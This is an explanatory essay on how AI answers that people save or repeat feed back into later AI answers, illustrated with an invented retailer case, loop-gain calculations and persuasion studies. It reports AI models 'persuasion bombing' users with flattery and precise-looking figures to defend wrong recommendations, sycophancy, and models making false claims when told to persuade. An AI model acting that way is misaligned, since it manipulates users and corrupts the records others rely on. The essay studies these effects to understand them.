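# How Adopted AI Answers Shape Later AI Answers

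## How an adopted answer becomes a source for later answers

People often store, publish, act on or repeat the answers they accept from an AI system. *Adoption* means accepting an answer in a way that leaves such a trace. The *source pool* is the documents, data and recorded beliefs that later answers can draw on. A feedback loop forms in five steps: a model produces an answer, someone adopts it, the adoption leaves a trace, the trace enters the source pool, and a later answer draws on it.

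Researchers studied such loops before chatbots were common. *Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in recommender systems, the software that suggests videos, products or driving routes. Users' choices become training data, the recommender's suggestions influence their next choices, and those choices go into the next round of training. People have always taken advice from librarians and friends, but that advice mostly went unrecorded. Online platforms record both the suggestion and the choice, and they can retrain on that record quickly and with little human oversight.

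Chatbots widen the loop because they both produce text and learn from text. Around half of US adults use chatbots, with 24% using them daily, according to *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center essay by Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026).

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developer trains it on an enormous amount of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers (the *weights*) until it predicts well what comes next. To answer a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete.

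Because of the random draw, the same question can produce different answers. For its study *AI Search Collapse*, Graphite, a firm that advises companies on their visibility in AI search, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 ten times who the best streamers on the video platform Twitch were, giving it the same web pages each time. Some names came up in all ten answers and others in only two. Someone who adopts an answer therefore keeps only one of those the model might have given, with no record of the rest.

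A model's weights stay fixed while it answers, but its *context* changes from one question to the next. *Context windows*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, defines the context window as all the text a model can refer to while it generates a response, including the response itself. The guide compares the window to working memory and distinguishes it from the training data. Current flagship Claude models can hold a million tokens in their context window, which Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* equates to about three copies of *Moby-Dick*.

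Some of the context comes from the user, and some of it the system retrieves from a collection of documents, such as the open web or one company's shared drive. This technique is called *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG. *Test-time Corpus Feedback* (2025) gives the usual scheme. For a question *q*, a retriever selects the *k* highest-ranked documents in the collection, *d*₁ to *d*ₖ, and the model *G* generates the answer from the question and the documents: *a* = *G*(*q*, *d*₁, …, *d*ₖ). Retrieval doesn't change the model's weights, so deleting a document from the collection ends its direct effect on later answers.

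*Retraining* changes the model's weights. The developer updates the model or trains its successor on newer data, which may include earlier AI output. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists the sources for Claude Opus 5, including Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), pages that the company's own crawler collected between March 2024 and July 2026, chats from users who allowed it, and synthetic text that AI models wrote. The company included the synthetic text deliberately, but the crawled pages and chats can also contain old AI answers that people published or pasted in.

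### One wrong summary, followed round the loop

In an invented example, a fault in a furniture retailer's warehouse software causes it to print wrong postcodes on some parcels. Customers see only that their sofa hasn't come.

1. At the end of March, a manager asks an AI assistant to summarise 300 complaints about late deliveries. Many customers have written that the courier never turned up, and the assistant's summary gives the courier as the probable cause.
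2. The manager accepts this. It sounds right, and checking it would mean an afternoon on the phone to the warehouse.
3. The manager saves the summary to the shared drive under the name "March complaints review".
4. The assistant can search the shared drive, and overnight the drive's index picks up the new file. The summary is now part of the source pool. (Saving a system's answers into the collection it will search later is *write-back*.)
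5. At the end of April, the manager asks for a new summary. The retriever returns the April complaints along with the March review. The complaints fit a bad courier and a bad label equally well, but the review points only to the courier, and the assistant writes that the courier problems "continued" in April.

The manager also files the April summary, and in May the retriever finds two documents that agree, although nobody has learned anything new about the courier since March.

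The loop could have failed at any point. The manager might have thrown the summary away or kept it in a folder that the assistant can't search. The retriever might have ranked the March review too low to include it. Or a customer might have attached a photograph of the misprinted label to an April complaint. That photograph would have been *fresh evidence*, an observation that does not derive from an earlier AI answer, and the assistant could have checked the March review against it.

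### The routes back and their speeds

The retailer's summary came back as a retrieved document, which is usually the quickest route. Inside a company, an answer can return as soon as its file is indexed. On the open web, it can return in under a day. In the Scientific American interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the reporter, Germain, describes posting an article on a little-visited personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with Germain first. The ranking was based on a made-up contest. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating it. A human wrote that page, but a search tool would have picked up pasted chatbot text in the same way.

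Some assistants also keep notes for themselves. In an example from Anthropic, a user states a preference on Tuesday and Claude writes it down. On Thursday, the software inserts the note into the context of a new conversation before the user's first message. If the note is wrong, Claude bases its answers in that conversation on the mistake.

AI-written pages already make up a good part of what search tools cite. Graphite ran an AI detector over the pages that ChatGPT cited in answer to the firm's test questions. The detector classed 38.9% of those pages as wholly or partly AI-written in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. Most of the questions were like "best restaurants in San Francisco", a type that marketers care about. The June figure was only 27.5% for more general how-to questions, so 42.7% probably overstates the share for ordinary use.

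An adopted answer takes longer to reach a model through retraining than through its context. Claude Fable 5.1 came out on September 1, 2026 with training data up to June, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* documentation, and Anthropic lists the same June cutoff for its successor, Fable 5.2. An answer published that autumn could therefore reach either model only through the context. The delay varies, and some of the training data for Opus 5 dates from the month of its release. Text that has influenced a model's weights also keeps its influence for a while. Anthropic does not plan to retire Fable 5.1 before September 2027, more than a year after its training data ends.

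Estimates of how much AI text web crawlers encounter vary with the counting method. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that about 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share had grown by about 8 percentage points a year since early 2025. The figure was 11.6% on the web's best-connected sites and 27.5% on the least connected. Bestvater and colleagues counted English pages flagged by a single detector and found only 10% in July 2026, though the share was over a third among pages that had appeared since ChatGPT's release. Visokay and colleagues covered all languages and corrected for the detectors' misses and false alarms, so their estimate is the better guide to what goes into a crawl. Neither figure measures adoption, because detectors identify AI style and can't distinguish an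 answer that somebody trusted and passed on from unread advertising copy.

People also carry earlier answers into new questions. The retailer's manager may never reopen the March review but still ask in May, "How much are the courier's delays costing us?" The question contains the old answer, and the assistant will probably work from it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a slower route through training data, in which models learn beliefs from human data, reinforce them with what they generate, and then reabsorb the reinforced beliefs. AI answers can also enter training data more directly. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) points out that some of the people who label data for training AI models hand the work to other AI models, or let their own use of AI influence their labels.

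Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested part of this route in the laboratory. Participants briefly viewed sets of twelve faces and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half the sets were sad, but participants answered "sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their responses classified 65% of sets as sad. New participants then did the task, judging each set before they saw the network's answer. The share of these initial judgements that were "sad" rose from about 50% at the start to 61% in the last block of trials. When participants saw human judgements instead of the network's, the bias did not grow. The experiment showed bias passing from people to a network and back to people, but it did not train a second network on the newly biased judgements, so it does not show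 what happens over many cycles.

In the last route, people act on an answer, their action changes the world, and later data record the change. Researchers call it *performative prediction* when a prediction influences the outcome it was supposed to predict. For example, when a navigation app sends many drivers down a quiet road, the road gets busy. At the retailer, the manager might add a "courier delay" box to the complaint form. Customers would tick it because it is the closest option to what happened, and in June the assistant would summarise hundreds of genuine customer responses that cite the courier. A form can change in a day, while a new hiring policy may take years to show up in the records. This route is the hardest to spot because the later data contain no AI text.

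### True answers travel the same way

This loop can form without anyone intending it. The manager wanted a summary, and the engineers who connected the assistant to the shared drive wanted it to be useful. Pedreschi and colleagues write of "unintended" outcomes at the level of the whole system. People can also exploit the loop on purpose. Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* reports that companies already publish chatbot-friendly pages about their own products in the hope that AI systems will cite them.

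The loop can repeat a correct answer as easily as a false one. If the March summary had correctly blamed the labelling software, the manager would have seen the right cause every month until someone fixed it, because the summary would have been filed and retrieved in the same way. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023), which sorts the loops in automated decision systems by their mathematical structure, concludes that they can perpetuate, reinforce or reduce bias. Glickman and Sharot also found that people who worked with an accurate AI got better at their task.

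### Less variety, more error, more confidence

These loops may make answers less varied or less accurate, or make people and models more confident in them than the evidence warrants. Each outcome can occur without the others, but people who worry about these loops often conflate them.

Suppose the retailer's manager had asked for the March summary ten times, and the assistant had blamed the courier in six versions, the warehouse in three and badly typed addresses in one. With the March review on file, it blames the courier in all ten April versions. If the warehouse was at fault, wrong answers have risen from seven in ten to ten in ten. If the courier was at fault, variety has fallen just as much, but correct answers have risen from six in ten to ten in ten.

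Variety can disappear by chance alone. In Graphite's example, ten rolls of a fair die have about a one-in-six chance of producing no 2. Reweighting the die to match those rolls would then make a 2 impossible. *Collapse* occurs when a system loses so much variety that it gives essentially the same answer every time, true or not. Most of Graphite's simulations, in which models retrieved articles based on their earlier answers, ended in collapse. But the firm left out questions with a single correct answer, so its results measure variety but not error. Axios notes that users want the same answer every time to a question like who won the 2024 Super Bowl.

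Data from the web suggest that variety can fall without accuracy falling too. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled newly published websites each month from August 2022 to May 2025. By the end, roughly 35% were AI-generated or AI-assisted. In months with more AI text, the sites tended to be more similar in meaning (a correlation of 0.47, *p* = 0.004). The rate of false statements showed no significant relation to the amount of AI text (−0.19, *p* = 0.27), although three quarters of the US adults in the accompanying survey believed they were meeting more falsehoods. With only 33 monthly samples, the study could easily have missed a modest rise in error. The loss of variety was also limited. Average similarity was 0.070 among AI sites and 0.053 among the others, on a scale where identical texts score 1.

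Confidence in an answer can grow while the answer stays the same. In March the retailer's summary gave the courier as the "probable" cause, and by May the assistant can truthfully write that two earlier reviews reached the same conclusion, although both go back to one guess. Treating a repeated belief as new, independent evidence for itself is *double counting*. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, tested whether two small language models would double count. They gave the models a chain of reports labelled as passing on an existing observation, so the models should not have changed their judgement at all. After eight such reports, models with ordinary training on the task had shifted by about one unit of log-odds on average, enough to turn a 50% judgement into 73% or 27%.

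Overconfidence can do harm even when the answer is right. If a courier really was to blame for a company's delivery problems in March, a manager who has read three reviews blaming the courier has little reason to phone the warehouse in August, when labelling errors start to cause problems.

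## How repeated adoption differs from one-off persuasion

Most research on AI persuasion measures what one conversation does to one person. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines persuasion as influence that shapes a belief or an action and that a person could, at least in theory, resist. The retailer's March summary fits that definition, since it left the manager believing that the courier was at fault. But by May the mistake was in two files on the shared drive, and the assistant would probably have repeated it to anyone who asked about late deliveries, whatever the manager believed.

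### What persuasion experiments measure

In a typical experiment, participants rate how far they agree with a statement, chat with a model told to argue for one side, and then rate the statement again. A control group skips the chat or talks about something neutral. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings, usually expressed in percentage points.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested one-off persuasion with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Opinion moved 9.4 points towards the model's side in the average condition, and the researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it 15.9 points. A chat with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word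 message from the same model. Models were most persuasive when they packed the conversation with factual claims, but about 30% of the claims were false in the most persuasive conditions, compared with 16% on average.

The evidence on whether AI persuades better than people has changed quickly. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no difference between AI and human persuaders (0.02 standard deviations, 95% interval −0.05 to 0.09). But seven of its twelve comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation, and several used GPT-3, a model from 2020.

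Newer models do persuade better than people in live conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for cash bonuses, but the AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did. Its advantage seems to come from writing faster and writing more. When the researchers held the AI to human typing speeds and message lengths, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

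### How long the effect lasts

Most of the effect wears off. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 study, researchers followed up with 2,782 participants five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the same study, people who had just talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave Save the Children about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than a control group did. When participants received a new bonus four and a half months later, the researchers could no longer detect an effect.

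The effect of a single conversation can disappear within minutes. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 US adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in a city where their partner doesn't want to live. For one of the dilemmas, 150 participants first talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had been told to help them think without recommending anything. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text. On a questionnaire immediately afterwards, those who had talked to a model gave more weight to personal interests, relative to social ones, than the readers did. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale. Everyone then spent about six minutes writing advice on another dilemma without AI, and by the end of that task the difference had disappeared.

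One small experiment points the other way. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated how immoral various acts were, then discussed some of them with a chatbot that tried to shift their ratings. Where the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 on a nine-point scale, and two weeks later it was 6.8. This result deserves less weight than those of the larger studies. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way even without persuasion when people repeat a test. The comparison scenarios started near the middle, so they would have shown little of that drift. Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled out drift as the explanation, but only 47 people took part in the follow-up, so it would be good to see the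 result replicated.

### What changes when an answer leaves a trace

Rahman and colleagues also looked at the advice people wrote just after talking to a model. It shared more words with the messages they had received than with messages the same model had sent to someone else about the same dilemma. Participants couldn't paste text, so they had typed those words themselves. Their values returned to roughly where they had been within minutes, but the advice still contained the model's wording. If they had posted that advice on a forum, a search tool could have retrieved it years later.

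Persuasion changes a person's mind, while adoption also changes the sources available for later AI answers, and those sources can stay changed after the person's view shifts again. The retailer's manager might stop blaming the courier in April, after a friendly call with the driver, and forget that the March review exists, but the assistant would still find the review in May.

A stored answer can also renew its own effect. Suppose the manager reads a fresh summary every month, that 40% of each summary's effect on the manager's opinion survives until the next one, and that the effects add up. The total effect right after each reading would climb towards about 1.7 times that of a single summary. Just before the next reading, it would settle at about two thirds of a single summary's effect instead of fading to nothing. Whether effects add up like this is unknown, and Hackenburg and colleagues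 (2026) list it as a question for future work. But some renewal seems likely whenever people keep asking about the same subject and the old answer keeps reappearing.

An adopted answer can also come back to people who weren't part of the original conversation. A new colleague who joins the retailer in June might ask the assistant which suppliers have been causing trouble. The colleague never saw the March summary and has no earlier opinion for it to change. The participants in a persuasion experiment are the people who had the conversation, so its data would not include the new colleague.

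The new colleague would also see the claim in a more convincing form. Someone who changes their mind after one chat can remember that the idea came from one chatbot. The new colleague would find several reviews that seem to agree, and could easily mistake them for independent evidence. Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan, in *Can AI persuade us?*, warn that AI-written posts from networks of accounts can create the appearance of widespread agreement. At the retailer, one assistant and a tidy manager can create the same appearance.

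In most persuasion experiments, researchers give the model a side to argue, whereas the retailer's loop formed unintentionally. The models in Rahman and colleagues' study had no side to argue, and people's priorities still shifted for a few minutes. The loop doesn't require even that shift, because a wrong but plausible summary can be filed without changing anyone's values.

### Loop gain

*Loop gain* is the average number of further adoptions that one adoption causes. Three numbers determine it:

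- *n*, the number of later answers that the stored answer reaches, for instance because a retriever puts it into the model's context;
- *p*, the chance that each of those answers repeats the claim;
- *a*, the chance that somebody adopts and stores an answer that repeats it.

Multiplying them gives the gain: *g* = *n* × *p* × *a*.

Suppose several managers use the retailer's shared drive and the March review appears in the context of four later answers. Half of those answers repeat the claim about the courier, and the managers file 40% of the ones that do. Then *g* = 4 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8, so the March review leads to 0.8 further adoptions on average.

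Each of those leads to another 0.8 on average, which makes 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 in the next round, then 0.512, and so on. Counting the original adoption as 1, the total is

*T* = 1 + *g* + *g*² + *g*³ + …

Multiplying both sides by *g* gives *gT* = *g* + *g*² + *g*³ + …, which is the same sum without the 1 at the start. So *gT* = *T* − 1, and therefore

*T* = 1/(1 − *g*).

This holds only when *g* is below one. Otherwise the rounds don't shrink and the sum has no limit. At the retailer, *T* = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5, the March review plus four later adoptions.

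Suppose an update makes the assistant's summaries slightly more convincing, and the managers file 45% of the answers that repeat the claim instead of 40%. The gain rises to 4 × 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.9. The first round then produces 0.9 further adoptions instead of 0.8, a 12.5% increase that matches the increase in the summaries' persuasiveness. Over the whole life of the loop, the total doubles from five to ten.

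How much a small change matters depends on the gain at the start:

| Gain before | Total adoptions | Total if *a* rises by 12.5% | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.13 | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.29 | 14% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 10 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 10 | no limit (*g* is now just above 1) | – |

A more persuasive model hardly changes the total in a weak loop. A small increase in persuasiveness has a large effect only when the gain is already close to one.

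The doubling also takes a long time to show. Four rounds after the original adoption, the retailer's total would be 3.4 with the old assistant and 4.1 with the new one, a difference of 22%. With a gain of 0.9, the total reaches nine of the ten adoptions 21 rounds after the original, or nearly two years at one round a month.

These totals are averages, and single cases vary widely. If each of the four later answers has an independent 20% chance (0.5 × 0.4) of leading to another adoption, then about 41% of stored answers lead to none, even with a gain of 0.8. A few others start long chains. An organisation could look into one wrong summary, find that nobody ever reused it, and generalise too far from that one case.

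The formula assumes that *n*, *p* and *a* stay the same from round to round. But *p* may rise once the retriever starts returning three documents with the same claim, and *n* may fall as newer files push the March review down the ranking. Some models of how ideas spread have no constant rate, because people in them adopt an idea only after enough others have.

The formula also omits saturation. The retailer's managers ask a limited number of questions about deliveries, so even a loop with a gain above one would level off once there were no more questions or everyone had heard about the courier.

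Finally, the formula assumes that nobody corrects the mistake. One photograph of a misprinted label could end the chain, but without such evidence, readers may not be much help. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

The formula is therefore a poor forecast of what will happen in any particular office. It still helps show which kinds of change matter, and why two tools that look alike after one conversation might have very different effects after fifty.

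### Word of mouth, and loops that go nowhere

Persuasion has a gain of its own, because people pass on what others have persuaded them of, so it differs from AI loops in a less simple way than fading while they grow. Nickerson (2008), in *Is Voting Contagious?*, ran two field experiments in which canvassers called on households with two registered voters. Whoever answered the door heard either an appeal to vote or, as a placebo, a pitch about recycling. About 60% of the appeal's effect on voting passed to the other voter, who hadn't come to the door.

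Under the formula, a gain of 0.6 would give a total of 2.5. But each of these households had only one other voter to reach, so the total inside the household was 1.6. The effect might have spread further at work or in the pub, but the experiment didn't measure that.

On the internet, the gain from word of mouth is usually lower. Goel, Watts and Goldstein (2012), in *The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks*, traced how people picked up things from one another in seven settings, including news stories on Twitter, a Facebook app and a paid phone service. When someone might have had several influences, they credited only the earliest, to count each adoption once. On average, each person who adopted independently accounted for between 1.1 and 1.4 adoptions, including their own. If that total is read as 1/(1 − *g*), the gain *g* is roughly 0.1 to 0.3. In every setting, at least 73% of the chains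 ended with the person who started them, and at most 6% of adoptions happened more than one step away from a starter.

Those figures suggest that things "go viral" less often than intuition says, and there is little reason to think the typical AI answer spreads more. Most people who ask a chatbot how long to boil an egg read the answer and close the window. Nobody stores it, so *a* is zero. If the retailer's manager had saved the March review in a folder the assistant can't search, *n* would have been close to zero, apart from anything the manager typed into later questions. For answers like these, a persuasion experiment measures nearly all of the effect.

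Some AI loops could still have a much higher gain than a link on Twitter, partly because files last longer. The Twitter chains that Goel and colleagues followed generally ended within a day or two, while a document on a shared drive can turn up in answers for as long as it stays there, which raises *n*.

The decision to store an answer may also disappear. Goel and colleagues suggest that the spread they observed stayed small partly because each person had to choose to adopt something and to pass it on. They contrast this with email viruses, which copy themselves without the user's permission and have reached millions of computers. If the retailer set its assistant to file every summary automatically, and if automatic filing counts as adoption, *a* would rise from 0.4 to 1 and the gain from 0.8 to 2, even though no model had become more persuasive.

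A single document can also reach many people in one step. In two of the four largest chains that Goel and colleagues found, almost everyone got the item directly from one user with a very large following. Similarly, a web page that a popular search assistant cites in thousands of answers has a very large *n*, even if hardly any readers republish what they read.

### What single-conversation safety tests miss

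AI developers run persuasion experiments as safety tests too. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants rated a belief about public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100. They then either discussed it for at least five exchanges with the model, which had a hidden goal, or read one-sided information cards. Afterwards they rated the belief again and decided whether to act on it, first in principle and then with money. The model changed both beliefs and behaviour, though the size of the effect varied between topics and countries.

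This is a reasonable way to test whether a model can persuade people, but it covers only part of *a*, the chance of adoption, which is one of the three numbers in the loop gain. Participants could commit to a view, but the test did not track whether they would save the model's answer or forward it to a colleague. The other two numbers depend heavily on the software around the model and on the customer's filing habits. Two companies could use the same model, with the same test score, and have loop gains of 0.05 and 0.9.

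A test can also be too small to detect a difference that matters. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 40% and a 45% adoption rate, at the usual 5% significance level, a test needs about 1,500 people per group. The DeepMind studies each had about 1,100 participants divided among three conditions, which is plenty for the large effects they were designed to find. But a study of that size would often find no significant difference between the retailer's old and new assistants, even though one would eventually produce twice as many adoptions as the other.

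The test looks for persuasion and manipulation, not repeated adoption. Akbulut and colleagues treat persuasion as influence directed at changing someone's mind, and manipulation as the kind that gets around a person's reasoning. A model could do well on both measures and still write "probably the courier" at the top of a summary because the complaints suggest it. A model with an alarming score might also do little lasting damage in an app that keeps no record of its chats, because most effects fade quickly.

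Longer studies fill part of the gap. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) collected four weekly conversations from each of 770 Italian adults, who kept to the same topic and model. After each session, participants reported how much their opinion had changed and how firmly they held it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) studied 1,400 US adults over three weeks, during which those in the AI groups talked to a chatbot about personal problems twelve times. Such studies can show whether an effect lasts with repeated exposure. But both measured only the people who took part, so they would miss someone like the retailer's new colleague.

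To measure loop gain directly, researchers would have to let participants save whatever they liked, let the assistant search the saved files, and bring in new participants who had never seen the first answers. They could plant a wrong claim in one early answer and count how many people had saved it after ten rounds. They would also need a second group whose assistant couldn't search the saved files, since some people would arrive at the same wrong claim on their own.

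## Why some answers are adopted and others are not

Loop gain includes *a*, the chance that somebody adopts and stores an answer that repeats a claim. That chance varies even between answers to the same question. The retailer's manager might save a summary that blames the courier but close one that lists three possible causes without saving it, so only the first can be used as a source in April. Traits that make people adopt an answer therefore become more common in the source pool, even if they have nothing to do with accuracy.

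Software also filters answers, for instance when a model favours text it wrote or an AI agent copies work because it is labelled "accepted". At the retailer, though, a person decides which answers to keep.

### A small advantage, repeated

Suppose one answer blames the courier for the late sofas and a rival answer blames the labels. Managers adopt the courier answer 60% of the times they see it and the label answer 50% of the time. At the start, 10% of the reviews on the shared drive blame the courier. Each round, the assistant writes new summaries that repeat the two answers in proportion to their share of the drive. The summaries that managers adopt then replace the old reviews.

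If *x* is the courier answer's share, its share in the next round is

*x*′ = 0.6*x* / (0.6*x* + 0.5(1 − *x*)).

The odds are easier to follow than the share. Dividing the adopted courier summaries by the adopted label summaries gives

*x*′/(1 − *x*′) = (0.6/0.5) × *x*/(1 − *x*),

so the odds grow by a factor of 1.2 every round. They start at 1 to 9.

| Rounds | Share blaming the courier |
|---|---|
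| 0 | 10% |
| 6 | 25% |
| 12 | 50% |
| 18 | 75% |
| 25 | 91% |

This is *selection*, in which one answer displaces another because people adopt it more readily. The calculation doesn't include the real cause of the delays, so an answer's accuracy affects the result only if it changes the 0.6 or the 0.5.

Models can also make an answer more likely to be adopted by producing it more often. Fortune (2026) describes research led by Esade Business School in which models asked for workplace advice favoured the fashionable option over the one that fitted the case.

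### Winning by luck

One answer can win by chance even if people adopt all of them at the same rate, a process called *drift*. Suppose the drive holds ten reviews, one of which blames the courier. Each new review repeats the claim of a randomly chosen existing review and replaces another random one. The number of reviews blaming the courier rises and falls until all ten agree, and after that the losing answer can't return unless someone reintroduces it from outside. The courier answer has a 10% chance of winning, equal to its share at the start.

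In a small collection, luck can outweigh a real advantage. Suppose managers again favour the courier answer by a factor of 1.2. Population geneticists have a formula for the chance that *i* copies out of *N* eventually take over when copies replace each other one at a time:

(1 − 1.2⁻ⁱ) / (1 − 1.2⁻ᴺ).

A more adoptable answer that starts in one of ten reviews has only a 20% chance of taking over, so the less adoptable answer usually displaces it. If it starts in ten of a hundred reviews, the same 10% share, it has an 84% chance. Drift is weaker in a larger collection, which makes selection more reliable.

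An organisation sees only one outcome, and a drive full of courier reviews looks the same whether the courier answer spread by drift or because something about it made managers adopt it. Telling the two apart would take many runs. Suppose a hundred branches of the retailer each started with ten courier reviews out of a hundred. If about ten branches ended up blaming the courier, drift would explain it. If more than eighty did, something about the courier answer must be making managers adopt it.

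### Answers that read well

Good writing is one reason some answers are adopted. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy. In one part, 373 of them advised the head of a fictional clothing company on which of its three brands to invest in. They worked from a spreadsheet that looked complete and interview notes containing details that changed the answer. The researchers designed the case so that the April 2023 version of GPT-4 would get it wrong if a consultant simply pasted everything in.

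Of the consultants who worked without AI, 84.5% recommended the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those who had GPT-4 and 60% of those who had GPT-4 and some training in how to prompt it. The gap between the two AI groups could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08).

Graders who didn't know the right answer then scored how coherent and persuasive each memo was. On a ten-point scale, the average was 5.9 without AI, 6.9 with GPT-4 and 7.3 with GPT-4 and training. Wrong memos written with AI scored roughly 1.4 to 1.8 points higher than wrong memos written without it, which puts them at about 7. Correct memos written without AI averaged just under 6, so an executive who picked the best-written memo would often have picked a wrong one.

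Ready-made wording can also change what people say. In *Do We Write What AI Tells Us To?*, Saumure and Meyer asked participants to write an opinionated message, then showed them a GPT-4 revision that was more positive or more negative. The revisions substantially influenced what people wrote.

Direct answers are probably more likely to be adopted too. In March, the most accurate summary might have been that the complaints don't show whether the courier or the warehouse is at fault. But a manager can't do much with that, whereas "probably the courier" is short enough to put in the subject line of an email.

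Precise figures make an answer look as though it is based on measurement. A summary that attributes "43% of delays" to the courier looks much better in a report than one that attributes "many" delays to it, but may be no better founded. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, only 62% of GPT-4o's claims were accurate when the researchers told it to persuade people with facts, according to The Decoder.

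### Questioning the model

A careful user might question the model before adopting its answer. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes a study of 72 BCG consultants who did this while working on the brand case. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies. The replies escalated in three stages:

1. When consultants first questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 produced more statistics and information in support of it.
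2. When they pressed further, the replies became more emotional, with apologies, flattery and assurances of effort and transparency. The recommendation stayed the same.
3. When they still weren't satisfied, the replies drew on a wider mix of tactics, including claims to credibility, restated arguments and attempts to build rapport.

The researchers call this "persuasion bombing" and sort the tactics into appeals to credibility, logic and emotion. To appear credible, GPT-4 displayed its calculations or apologised for an error while calling it minor. Its logical appeals included data comparisons and precise-looking figures. Its emotional appeals included agreeing with the consultant's remarks and writing "we", as if they were partners. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the volume of unrequested data could overwhelm users and lead them to override their own judgement.

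The 72 consultants most likely belong to a larger group of 244. In the field experiment, 244 people had access to GPT-4 for the brand case, 125 with the prompting training and 119 without. Stackpole's (2026) Harvard Business Review article on the validation study also gives the sample as 244. If so, the 72 are those who tried to validate GPT-4's output. The prompt count may well cover all 244 people, since dividing it among 72 gives 60 prompts each, in a task that took AI users about half an hour on average.

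The study is good evidence of how GPT-4 replied, but weaker evidence that its rhetoric persuaded the consultants. The researchers observed conversations and did not vary the replies, so they can't tell how many consultants would have accepted the same recommendation from a model that argued more plainly. Some were evidently convinced, since Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026) report in *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* that consultants who asked GPT-4 to check its own work sometimes accepted its confident defence of a wrong answer.

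Downes, a critic of the study, doubts that the brand case has one correct answer and points out that the model dates from 2023. The first objection seems weaker, since 84.5% of the consultants who worked without AI chose the same brand. The model's age matters more, because later models have shown nearly the opposite fault.

In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) tested eight language models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3 and two versions of Llama 4. Each model answered multiple-choice questions and then received a conflicting answer, taken from another model but presented as the user's objection. The original answer was right in about half of the cases. Models accepted the conflicting answer more often when it came as an objection than when they saw both answers side by side. They were also more likely to accept an objection that included detailed reasoning, even when its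 conclusion was wrong, and they accepted casual remarks more often than formal critiques.

The kind of challenge may explain part of the difference. Many of the consultants asked GPT-4 to clarify or justify its recommendation, which invites more justification, while Kim and Khashabi's objections proposed another answer. If the retailer's manager asks "Are you sure it's the courier?", the AI may give more reasons to blame the courier, but it may switch to blaming the warehouse if the manager writes "I think it's the warehouse". Neither reply is much evidence of what went wrong with the sofas.

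All the models in both studies are more than a year old, so current assistants may do neither. Comparing rival answers side by side is probably a better test than arguing with the model. The validation study recommends checking facts outside the chat, which at the retailer still means spending an afternoon on the phone to the warehouse.

### Answers that agree with the user

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to fit its answers to what the user believes or wants to hear. It can raise adoption because people tend to like such answers. In experiments from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), sycophantic answers increased people's trust in the model and their intention to use it again, across different scenarios and kinds of participant.

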